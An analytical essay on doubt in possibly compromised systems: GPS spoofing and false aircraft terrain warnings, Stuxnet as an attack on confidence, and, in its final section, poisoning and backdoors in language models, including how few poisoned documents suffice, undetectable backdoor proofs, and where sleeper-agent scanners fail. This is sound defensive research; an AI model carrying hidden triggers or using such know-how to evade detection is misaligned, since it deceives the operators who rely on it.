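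A spoofing transmitter typically drowns out the real satellites with noise and then sends stronger counterfeit signals. The aircraft's receiver calculates a false position, altitude and time from them and passes these to other systems. The receiver's integrity check recalculates the position with each satellite left out in turn. If one result differs from the rest, the satellite omitted from it is probably faulty. When every signal is counterfeit and they all agree, the check finds nothing wrong.

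The flight management computer, which guides the aircraft along its route, may then use the false position because it appears to be the most accurate one available. IFALPA (2025), the international federation of airline pilots' associations, warns that this can happen even while the inertial and radio-based positions are still correct. The computer may also reject sound radio beacons on the ground because they appear too far away when measured from the false position.

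OPSGROUP counted at least 16 essential aircraft systems that use GPS in some way. How far a crew should extend its doubt about GPS to other systems depends on which ones use it.

| System | What it works from | Effect of spoofing, according to OPSGROUP |
|---|---|---|
| Basic ground proximity warnings | Height by radio altimeter, flaps, landing gear, glideslope | None |
| Enhanced ("look-ahead") terrain warnings | Satellite position and altitude, terrain database | False warnings, or none when needed |
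| Self-contained inertial navigation | Its own motion sensors | None, unless aligned to a false position before departure |
| Hybrid inertial navigation | Motion sensors corrected by GPS | False position or failure |
| Some weather radars | Satellite position, used to remove ground echoes | Crews report storms missing from the display |
| Clock and text messages to controllers | Satellite time | Wrong time, messages lost |

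A crew that knew this table could doubt the look-ahead warnings and still trust the basic ones, but many crews didn't know it. The workgroup found that crews commonly believed deselecting GPS in the flight management computer turns off the receiver and so protects the terrain warnings. Deselecting GPS does neither, so crews who believed this doubted the terrain warnings too little.

Experts also disagree about which systems spoofing affects. OPSGROUP says that the collision-avoidance system works normally for traffic within 40 nautical miles, but a later IFALPA bulletin warns that spoofing may cause errors in its tracking of other aircraft. Some extra caution about neighbouring systems is justified until such questions are settled for a particular aircraft type.

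### Why a warning can be false hours later

The enhanced ground proximity warning system (EGPWS) compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a map of terrain and warns of high ground ahead. It can take horizontal position from the inertial system if GPS fails, but it uses GPS altitude to calculate how high the aircraft is. Spoofing corrupts this calculation and can cause false warnings later in the flight, even after the real satellite signals return.

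The receiver may also keep false data. Every satellite broadcasts a description of its own orbit, which the receiver stores until it expires. OPSGROUP describes a bad case in which an aircraft is using satellites 1 to 10 when it enters a spoofed area. The spoofing transmitter imitates satellites 13 to 20, which are below the horizon, and sends false orbits for them with a time stamp several hours in the future. The aircraft then leaves the area, picks up satellites 1 to 10 again and shows the correct position and time.

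Over the next hours, satellites 1 to 10 set and 13 to 20 rise. The receiver now picks up genuine signals, but it keeps the false orbits because their time stamps are later than those of the real ones. It combines the genuine signals with the false orbits, so its calculated position becomes steadily less accurate.

How often this happens depends on the design of the receiver. OPSGROUP's example is a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. The aircraft encountered spoofing early on, and its recorded track was erratic for the rest of the journey. The workgroup considers a contaminated receiver a plausible but not established cause.

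If the mechanism is right, normal readings just after an aircraft leaves the spoofed area are weak evidence that its receiver has recovered, because the false orbits do no harm until their satellites rise. The workgroup's crew guidance suggests waiting for a period of normal readings, such as ten minutes, before deciding that spoofing has stopped. That is a sensible test of whether the counterfeit signal has gone, but it can't show that the receiver has no false orbits stored. To be sure of that, someone has to cut the receiver's power or command a "cold restart", which clears its memory. Many receivers do only a warm restart by themselves, which keeps the stored orbits.

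Persistent doubt is reasonable while its cause may still be present. After spoofing, a pilot has reason to doubt the look-ahead warnings for the rest of the flight if nobody has reset the equipment. If mechanics reset everything overnight and he still doubts the warnings the next day, over a region without spoofing, his doubt has outlasted its cause.

### Obeying, ignoring and switching off

According to slides from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, a pilot who gets a false "pull up" warning must either fly the mandatory escape manoeuvre or ignore the warning and go against two fundamental principles of flying, which are to trust the instruments and follow standard procedures. Spoofing can make the warnings repeat, and the crew can't mute them or turn them down.

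Some crews obey EGPWS warnings and climb. One air traffic control centre gave the workgroup its totals for January to July 2024, which included 595 reports classified as spoofing, 36 of EGPWS warnings and eight of climbs not coordinated with controllers. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because controllers notice an aircraft that suddenly climbs but may never hear of a crew that ignored its alarm.

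Obeying a terrain warning can also be dangerous. The aircraft may climb toward another one above it, and the collision-avoidance system's alerts have lower priority while the terrain warning sounds. A false alarm from a contaminated system can therefore weaken the protection that a working system provides. A crew that pulls up when the aircraft is slow also risks a stall.

Other crews were getting used to ignoring EGPWS warnings they had once always followed, according to OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing WorkGroup 2024* (2024), published when the workgroup launched. This claim comes from people who work with crews, and no count of ignored warnings supports it. Ignoring the warnings may have been correct if they were false, but crews might also ignore a real one out of habit.

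Crews can also turn off the look-ahead function with a switch. In 2026 an unnamed airline pilot told ABC 17 News that pilots sometimes have to do this to silence the alarms. It usually makes sense in the cruise, where a terrain warning is almost certainly false because no mountain reaches an airliner's normal cruising altitude. It becomes a risk if the aircraft loses cabin pressure over mountains and has to descend quickly, or if the crew forget to turn the function back on before the approach.

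If the crew switch off the terrain warning during the approach, they lose a warning they might need. If they leave it on and break off the approach after a false warning, they may get the same warning at the same place when they try again. Both warnings may come from the same corrupted altitude, so the second adds very little evidence of high ground.

### What the guidance asks crews to do

The GPS Spoofing Workgroup's crew guidance (2024) collects pilots' practices and expert advice, but company procedures and manufacturers' instructions take precedence over it. It advises inhibiting the look-ahead function at cruising altitude only where company procedure allows, and setting a reminder to restore it. The reminder should be tied to a point on the route, because spoofing may have changed the clock.

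The guidance tells crews to expect false look-ahead warnings during the approach and to agree beforehand how they will respond. It says they should obey every basic warning immediately, since spoofing doesn't affect those. In effect, this requires component-specific trust within one warning system. The guidance also advises against approaches that depend on GPS unless the crew are certain everything is working normally, and asks them to record any spoofing in the aircraft's technical log so that mechanics reset the receiver.

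OPSGROUP proposed a larger change to the procedure in its report. Pilots would take a few seconds, perhaps five, to consider the weather, the altitude and the likely cause before responding, rather than reacting by reflex. That would prevent some needless and dangerous climbs. But at 250 knots an aircraft covers about 640 metres in five seconds, and the reflex exists because crews who stop to think about a true warning may hit the ground. A pause is much easier to justify in clear daylight than in cloud among mountains.

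*Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) revised on 3 July 2026, reports false "pull up" warnings in cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some led to rapid climbs that crews had not coordinated with controllers. It also warns that position or altitude data may mislead crews later in the flight. EASA asks airlines to train crews to recognise interference, report it in standard phrases, and follow the manufacturer's instructions for their aircraft type.

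These are recommendations, and EASA did not consider the problem an unsafe condition that would justify a mandatory directive. In a separate post that month, EASA's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) said that the developments did not mean aviation was becoming unsafe and that the aircraft stays fully controllable. OPSGROUP is more alarmed. Its report names the loss of reliable terrain warnings as its greatest safety concern and warns that spoofing could undo decades of work to stop crews flying sound aircraft into the ground. The two organizations may disagree less than they seem to, because a fully controllable aircraft can still have a warning system that its crew can't use.

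### Has trust in sound warnings fallen?

The interference itself is well measured. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), published by the airlines' trade association IATA, gives rates of GPS signal loss based on onboard data from airlines in IATA's exchange programme. The rate doubled from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, and the provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. The rates do not cover spoofing, for which IATA was still developing a measure when it published them in February 2026.

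More recent counts of affected flights are hard to compare with those of 2024. The Allied Pilots Association, a US pilots' union, put spoofing at more than a thousand flights a day in late 2024 and said that incidents were continuing into 2025. Benoit Figuet, whose company also supplied data to the workgroup, told ABC 17 News in 2026 that GPS interference affected around 900 flights a day. The lower figure might reflect a decline, the difference between "interference" and "spoofing" as categories, or a change in how many aircraft fly near war zones. In August, Boeing (2026) still listed false terrain warnings among the effects observed on aircraft.

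The evidence on crews is mostly opinion. Almost 2,000 people, nearly all of them pilots, answered the workgroup's survey, and 74 per cent had experienced spoofing. About 70 per cent rated their concern about its effect on flight safety as very high or extreme, and 77 per cent reported at least a moderate effect on workload. People who have experienced spoofing are more likely to answer such a survey, and OPSGROUP says the 74 per cent figure doesn't estimate how many pilots have experienced it. Concern about safety is also different from distrust. A pilot can be extremely concerned about spoofing because he wants to keep trusting his terrain warnings and knows that he can't.

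OPSGROUP lists delayed responses and lower trust in the whole ground proximity warning system among the effects of spoofing. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for more robust navigation, says in *"PULL UP, PULL UP!" yet again* that interference reduces confidence in aircraft systems and can slow reactions. Both claims are credible as expert judgement. The simulator study of airline pilots is consistent with them, but those pilots had just watched the system fail, and nobody had told them that the attack was over.

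The evidence does not show that crews have lost trust in warning systems that work properly. Much of the distrust concerns look-ahead warnings that may really be false, on flights where spoofing is known to have occurred and only its after-effects are uncertain. To show that doubt has spread or persisted without good reason, investigators would need to look at basic warnings, which spoofing does not affect, and at flights on which the equipment was not corrupted.

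Airlines may already have the data to test whether doubt spreads in this way. Flight recorders could show how many seconds pass between a basic "pull up" warning and the pilot's first movement of the controls. Using flights on aircraft that have never been near spoofing, airlines could compare crews who have often met it with crews who have not. Slower responses among the first group would be strong evidence of spread, provided that the two groups flew similar routes and had similar training. IATA reports a proposal to analyse EGPWS activations linked to spoofing and jamming. Such a study would also have to include warnings on unspoofed flights, because crews should still obey those without hesitation.

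## Doubt as the attacker's aim

Military units direct spoofing at drones and missiles, and as a side effect airline crews doubt their terrain warnings. An attacker could also cause doubt deliberately. If operators stop using an uncompromised system because someone might have tampered with it, the attacker has put it out of action without breaking in.

Libicki (2011), in *Cyberwar as a Confidence Game*, argues that the United States could use the threat of cyberattack to make hostile governments doubt that their military networks would work in a war. Those governments can't prove that their networks are free of hidden code meant to activate when fighting starts. He writes that "the target of the attack is not the system but confidence in it".

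The argument that an adversary may aim to create doubt has three premises. Creating doubt takes fewer resources than causing damage. Doubt makes operators check more, slow down or abandon the system. These reactions benefit the adversary even if nobody has altered the system.

### What a bluff costs and what it gains

Libicki supports the first premise by comparing a demonstrated break-in with a hint of one. An attacker who proves he has broken in reveals the weakness he used, and the owner fixes it. A hint reveals no weakness, so the owner doesn't know what to fix. She can search the system, but finding nothing doesn't prove that nothing is there, and any unexplained code she finds may be a harmless glitch.

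A hint saves an adversary effort only if people believe it, though. Anyone can start a rumour, and if rumours are as common about sound systems as about compromised ones, then by Bayes' rule hearing one should leave the probability of a compromise unchanged. An adversary therefore needs a reputation for being able to carry out such attacks, and earning one may take expensive real attacks. Libicki relies on an existing reputation, the belief among many foreigners that US intelligence agencies know everything. He warns that a hint they could test might fail and destroy that belief.

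The second premise concerns behaviour, and Libicki writes mostly about governments. He argues that a government becomes less willing to go to war if it believes its systems have been hacked, has no other systems to use, expects to do worse as a result, and is free to stay out of the war. The operator of a ground vehicle in the middle of a mission may not have that last freedom. Libicki also suggests that soldiers may refuse to bet their lives on an infected system until it has been completely cured, but he offers no evidence for this. The officers in the ground vehicle experiment mostly responded well to false alerts.

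The invented figures for the ground vehicle show how much depends on this premise. If a rumour makes the operator take over a sound vehicle, she loses 0.13 per mission, because she drives worse than it does. If she doesn't notice a real compromise, she loses 7.98, counting each attack error as 20. The rumour does less than 2 per cent as much harm per vehicle, but it can reach a whole fleet. If it makes the operators of 100 sound vehicles take over for one mission each, they lose 13 in total, which is more than the loss from one unnoticed compromise. If only one in twenty of them takes over, the total is 0.65.

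### What the engineers at Natanz could see

The usual example of an attack on confidence is Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged the fragile, high-speed centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reprints parts of a 2012 *New York Times* article in which David Sanger reported that the United States and Israel had developed the worm. When centrifuges began spinning out of control in 2008, the Iranians were mystified, according to messages that US intelligence intercepted. No two attacks were exactly alike, and the control room received signals that everything was normal. One of the planners told Sanger they thought the Iranians would blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence".

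Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* reconstructs two kinds of attack from the code, and the readings stayed normal for a different reason in each. The earlier attack recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The later one, from 2009, sped the rotors up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop. It replayed nothing, although many accounts say it did. It suspended the plant's own control program, so any display of rotor speed would have kept showing the last value, which would have looked right because the speed was normally constant.

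The engineers also had an ordinary explanation for the breakages. Their centrifuges were an obsolete design that Iran had never run reliably, and grey dots marking machines out of service often appeared on the control screens. Lewis (2020), in *Stuxnet*, drawing on a book by Singer and Friedman, describes low morale at the plant and says nobody there considered a cyberattack. The controls had no internet connection, and people thought a cyberattack couldn't cause physical damage. An outsider can hardly know that the idea never occurred to anyone, but the engineers had good reasons to look for other causes first.

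Before the discovery, the engineers probably doubted their equipment and their own competence. They were uncertain and had plenty to think about but, as far as anyone knows, did not perceive malice, so they were not suspicious as Bobko and his co-authors define the term. They also seem to have kept trusting the control system, and the attack depended on that trust. An engineer who doubted the displays might have looked for evidence that didn't come from them. Langner thinks that staff who took off their ear protection could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again.

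### Was lost confidence the aim, and did it happen?

Hagerott (2014), a former chief nuclear engineer in the US Navy, argues in *Stuxnet and the vital role of critical infrastructure operators and engineers* that Stuxnet was aimed mainly at people. He thinks the attackers wanted to confuse the Iranians, erode their technical confidence and cause long delays, and that they "largely achieved" these goals. He also calls the operators' slow response and lack of vigilance egregious. Both judgements can be true, because people can lose faith in their own skill while trusting their instruments too much.

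According to Langner's analysis, the Stuxnet attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but held back. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock, so Langner thinks that destroying all the running ones would have delayed the programme by no more than two years, the same delay he attributes to Stuxnet. In his view, slow, unexplained damage would cause about the same delay and also make the engineers feel unable to understand the control systems.

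Secrecy could also explain the restraint, as Langner recognises. A sudden mass failure would have led to an investigation, and the investigators would probably have found the code. The planner's remark about incompetence is ambiguous in the same way, because engineers who blame themselves don't look for a saboteur. Michigan Public's *'Obama's Secret Wars' Against America's Threats* (2012) provides more direct evidence, reporting a radio interview in which Sanger said an official had told him that the purpose was "to make them feel stupid".

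It is harder to establish whether the engineers did lose confidence. Sanger said in the interview that the Iranians fired people and took centrifuges offline while they looked for the cause. Those are the kinds of harm the second premise predicts, but his sources included officials who, Langner remarks, were eager to boast about the operation. In a short response to Sanger's article, Langner also infers that the plant had probably dismissed operators for supposed errors and might have found it hard to replace them. Hagerott gives no evidence from the engineers themselves.

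Production figures offer a partial check. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a report for the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used international nuclear inspectors' reports to assess the damage. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Officials close to the inspectors said that up to 10 per cent could fail in a year anyway, or about 870 of the 8,692 installed at the peak. So the plant lost slightly more centrifuges in a few months than it might normally lose in a year.

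(Sanger's article puts the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010, several months later. There may have been two episodes, or one of the accounts may have the date wrong.)

Yet the plant's rate of enriched uranium production rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed up for months. The rate was still far below what the centrifuges were designed to achieve, and after February the plant used more uranium for each unit it produced. Albright and colleagues call the worm's overall effect "hard to assess".

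Their figures for one section of the plant could reflect a loss of confidence. In June 2009, 12 of its 18 cascades, which are linked groups of 164 centrifuges, were enriching uranium. By November only six were, and the other 12 stood under vacuum without uranium. Engineers might have stopped feeding uranium into those centrifuges because they no longer trusted them, or because they were dealing with a mechanical fault. Iran kept installing centrifuges in another section, so its managers had evidently not given up on the technology.

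Rising output doesn't prove that the engineers were confident, since a worried workforce can still replace broken machines quickly. But it counts against Hagerott's claim of success, because long delays were among the goals he lists. According to Sanger, the official US estimate was a delay of 18 months to two years, which some outside experts rejected. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considers the evidence of any impact circumstantial and inconclusive.

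Longer-run figures don't show whether Stuxnet reduced Iran's production of enriched uranium. The Cato Institute points out that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. A stockpile grows as long as the plant produces more than Iran uses, so it could have grown this much and still been smaller than it would have been without the worm. According to a report quoted in the newspaper Dawn, Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium.

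### After the discovery

Security companies identified the worm in 2010, which gave the engineers at Natanz reason to doubt the integrity of their controls. It is unclear when they first knew about it. In November 2010 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier, but that vigilance had prevented any harm. The same month, President Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

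Iran also stopped enrichment at Natanz for a time that November without giving a reason, after widespread fluctuations in how the centrifuges were running. Albright and colleagues ask whether Iran was dealing with damage or trying to remove the worm. If it was removing the worm, production was lost because of doubt about the system's integrity, though stopping was a reasonable response. Western specialists doubted that Iran had removed Stuxnet completely, and the engineers could not easily have proved them wrong.

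Libicki also cites the nuclear power station at Bushehr. Iranian officials at first denied that Stuxnet had affected anything there, but within weeks they arrested several people connected with the plant and accused them of spying. Reports had suggested that a Russian contractor brought the worm in, and Libicki thinks this may have made it harder for the Iranians to trust and work with such contractors. He concludes that Stuxnet may have succeeded merely by making Iranians lose confidence in their nuclear projects, even if it "failed" as sabotage.

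That conclusion is conditional. The case can't show whether a bluff about a plant that was running well would have had the same effect, because the worm was real throughout. The engineers were watching machines break before the discovery, and afterwards they knew that malicious software written for equipment like theirs had spread through Iran. Nobody can separate the losses caused by doubt from those caused by damage.

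### Military interest in trust

The US Air Force has treated lost trust as an effect that cyber operations might cause and planners might use. AFOSR, its basic research office, set out a programme on trust and suspicion in cyberspace with both defensive and offensive aims. Planners of air strikes have charts of each munition's likely effects, but according to the programme description, cyber operators have little comparable guidance. Its example is a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic until it fails. Besides the failure itself, the attack has "secondary and tertiary effects on subsequent human trust in systems". Modelling these effects would help planners choose the timing and targets of later operations.

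AFOSR wanted users to report signs of a real intrusion but not harmless glitches, since each false report wastes investigators' time. An adversary who made users suspicious of every glitch could therefore divert investigators from real intrusions.

The Air Force was describing what it wanted to learn, which shows interest in such operations but doesn't show that they work. The example also begins with a real system failure, which makes it closer to Natanz than to a bluff.

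### Carrying on, or hardening

Operators and governments may keep using their systems despite doubts about them. Libicki accepts that a state could keep buying networked weapons because it expects the effects of a cyberattack to be temporary. He doubts that a strategy of creating doubt would work against Russia, and sees only limited scope for it against China. The United States worries a lot about attacks on its networks but, in his view, has no better option than to keep using and protecting them.

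He also thinks the strategy would fail against commercial systems. Companies use their systems every day and criminals often attack them, so the owners can see that the systems work most of the time. A military network gets its real test only in war. An operator with a long record of uneventful trips therefore has good reason to dismiss a vague threat, unless she has reason to fear a patient attacker.

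A threat can also lead the target to protect itself better. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes Barzashka's argument that the worm led Iran to protect its nuclear sites more carefully, which made later cyberattacks on them harder. She thinks Stuxnet may have benefited Iran overall, partly because the world believed the programme had suffered a major setback and Iran could continue it quietly.

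Libicki answers that a vague hint gives the target nothing specific to repair. But the target can take general measures, such as disconnecting some systems, and he counts it as a victory for the attacker if a state gives up networked weapons. An argument that treats every reaction that burdens the target as a success for the attacker is hard to refute. A reaction should count as a success only if the target loses more by reacting than it gains in protection. Suppose a rumour leads the ground vehicle's owner to install a sentinel and an independent check. With one attack in 1,000 missions and attack errors counted as 20, these cut her expected loss by about 23 per cent. The rumour has left her better off unless the equipment and delays lose her more than they save.

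## Learned models whose integrity cannot be fully checked

An owner who wants to answer a rumour about her vehicle's software can have engineers read the code and compare it with a trusted copy. That helps less if the vehicle relies on a machine-learned model, for example to recognise obstacles in camera images. A training program produces such a model by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers to a large set of examples, so the model has no human-written rules for the engineers to read.

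Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two threats to language models. An attacker can hide malicious code in the files that store or run the model, and existing malware scanners look for such code. He can also tamper with training so that the weights produce the behaviour he wants while the code remains sound.

### What training can hide

*Data poisoning* means altering the data a model learns from. A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Attackers can use poisoning to create a backdoor, but poisoned data may instead make a model worse in general. Someone who controls the training can plant a backdoor without altering the data.

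An engineer reading conventional code could find an instruction to turn left whenever a certain road sign appears. If a model has learned the same rule, the rule usually depends on many weights, none of which looks wrong on its own. The difference is one of degree, since large programs also contain flaws that reviewers miss for years, but those reviewers at least know what a malicious instruction would look like.

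The owner of a model can use a file signature to check that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it, but not to check the training data. If someone poisoned the data before then, the developer will have signed a poisoned model in good faith, and the signature will still match.

Ordinary testing has a similar gap. If a trigger appears by chance in a fraction f of normal inputs, the probability that n tests all miss it is (1 − f)^n. When f is one in a million, there is a 99 per cent chance that 10,000 tests will all miss it. If the attacker picks a phrase that nobody would type by accident, f is practically zero and more ordinary tests don't help, just as clean trips don't rule out a patient attacker.

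Testers also cannot try every possible trigger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. Even 32,000 tokens allow about 3 × 10^22 five-token sequences, so a tester who tried a million a second would need about a billion years.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Many language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers studying poisoning had previously assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model that learns from 260 billion tokens, the attacker would need roughly 155,000 documents to reach that share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents could be enough.

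The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and the two smallest also on half and on double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 randomly placed poisoned documents. These taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a behaviour that researchers can measure before a model has learned to follow instructions.

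The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The extra clean text did not weaken the backdoor, so an attacker's task may get easier as developers collect text from more places.

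Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. They taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and whether the model also saw 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples made little difference.

Gibberish is easy to notice, though, and an attacker who wants a subtler effect may need more documents. The study did not test whether backdoors planted during the main training survive safety training before release, and it describes earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor. Many models in use also have more than 13 billion weights. The poisoned documents were in the training set from the start, so the experiments don't show how many a developer's filters would have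 removed.

The study makes poisoning more plausible without showing that anyone has poisoned a model in use. An operator who thought poisoning took 155,000 documents should raise her estimate of the risk. But the finding applies to every model that learns from web text, so it gives her no reason to suspect her own model more than any other.

### When no efficient test can find a backdoor

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a strict sense. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on cases it has held back. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

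The paper proves different results depending on what the bank can examine. If the bank can only submit applications and see the answers, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The bank could not find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ unless it could forge digital signatures.

In the stronger result, the bank can read every weight and all the training data. The company trains the model by the agreed method and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient test can then tell the altered model from one trained honestly. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, some also used in cryptography, are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. It covers only particular kinds of model, with a single layer of computation between input and output.

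Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is true for a tester who sees only the model's answers, but it goes further than their proof for a tester who can read the weights. The result also concerns a dishonest trainer, and doesn't show that an outsider who gets some documents into the training data can plant an undetectable backdoor.

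*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to networks with many layers, provided that the first layer is fixed, random and compresses the input, and that the later layers never magnify or shrink differences too much. Even with unlimited computing time, a tester could do only slightly better than guessing at whether such a network has the backdoor. The trainer can use the backdoor to find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same.

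Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions. Someone without the key could produce stronger manipulated inputs than the keyholder could, so that backdoor was undetectable but gave its owner no special power. Other researchers have extended the theory to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider their methods far from practical.

The 2022 paper suggested, however, that an attacker who can only poison data would probably leave detectable traces. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related point about the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Suppose the attacker can influence training only through the labels, the answers attached to the training examples. If the training program learns his rule well enough to recognise new triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program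 and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the training program can't learn it either, so the backdoor won't work.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the first two tests, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the rule depended either on one secret position or on a secret weighted sum of all 16. The other tests used backdoors from earlier research. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

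| What the trigger depends on | Accuracy of the attacker's backdoor | Accuracy of the defender's copy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Patterns of word choice | 90% | 88% |

Attacker and defender succeeded or failed together, as the proof predicts. But the defender had up to 10,000 examples of triggers, while an operator with only a suspicion has none. Kaneko says such examples come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an incident. A method for guessing triggers could supply them for simpler rules, but in the experiment it searched for inputs that produced the malicious response, so the defender had to know that response. The theorem is therefore most useful after someone has seen the backdoor work.

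An operator's doubt is harder to settle if she suspects the company that trained her model than if she suspects a stranger who planted web pages.

### What detectors can find

Researchers mostly study language model backdoors that are planted by poisoning, and detectors have had some success in finding them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect.

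The scanner relies on these models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples. Given only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, a poisoned model often produces text from the data used to corrupt it, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 such outputs and looks for recurring strings. It then puts each recurring string in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. The model processes a real trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output changes and becomes less varied.

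The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor gave a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Six models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. All the models had 14 billion weights or fewer.

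Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. But a false alarm does little harm here, because the scanner returns candidate triggers. A tester can type one in and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which either confirms the compromise or removes the grounds for suspicion.

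A clean scan is harder to interpret. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner misses 12 per cent of them, as it did in the test. A clean scan then lowers the probability of a backdoor to about one in 8,200. If half of all backdoors are of kinds the scanner can't find, the probability falls only to about one in 1,800. Microsoft says the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor, works less well when a backdoor's response varies, and can't examine a model that customers reach only over the internet.

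Other methods recover less or require more prior information. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds text close to a trigger. For a model that responded to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, it ranked strings such as "deploy" first, although none of them set off the backdoor. For a model whose trigger came from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An investigator would still have to recognise these as clues. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used the model's internal activity to separate prompts with a trigger from prompts without one almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers.

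A trigger may also be a situation, such as the year being 2028, instead of a phrase. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers when they already knew the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u, asks for x + u and y − u, and then asks for the sum of the two results. Each question looks random, so a bad answer for the pair x and y does no harm. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common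 answer.

This method depends on knowing how correct answers relate to one another. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical forms, such as a straight-line relationship or a polynomial. Nobody knows such a form for recognising obstacles or summarising intelligence reports, so the operator can't yet clean her vehicle's model this way.

### What people do when a model may be poisoned

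No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how users, analysts or commanders change their trust in a learned model, or their use of it, after being told that it might be poisoned or backdoored. Any claim about how they would react is therefore an inference from other systems.

The closest comparison is probably the convoy experiment, in which suspicion was lowest among students whose possibly hacked route planner worked well. If users of language models react the same way, good everyday answers will reassure them, even though a model with a backdoor gives them too. The reactions of drivers who saw a ransom demand suggest that a minority of users might stop using a model even if its answers are good.

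Recent work on AI systems has looked at an attacker who wants people to believe a false answer, the opposite of Libicki's attacker, who wants them to doubt a sound system. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), more than 200 people made decisions with the help of an AI system that gave them either honest or misleading explanations. The paper argues that persuasive explanations can keep trust high even when the system is wrong, and that the "attack target is not model accuracy, but human reliance". The study is weak evidence about how warnings affect trust, because it varied the explanations and not what people had heard about tampering.

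How people react to a learned model may depend on what they can check. A programmer can read and run the code a language model gives her, so she may not care much where the model's training data came from. An operator can't check each of an obstacle detector's judgements at driving speed. If the officers in the ground vehicle study stayed calm because they could look at the vehicle, people who have no such check on a model might take a warning more seriously.

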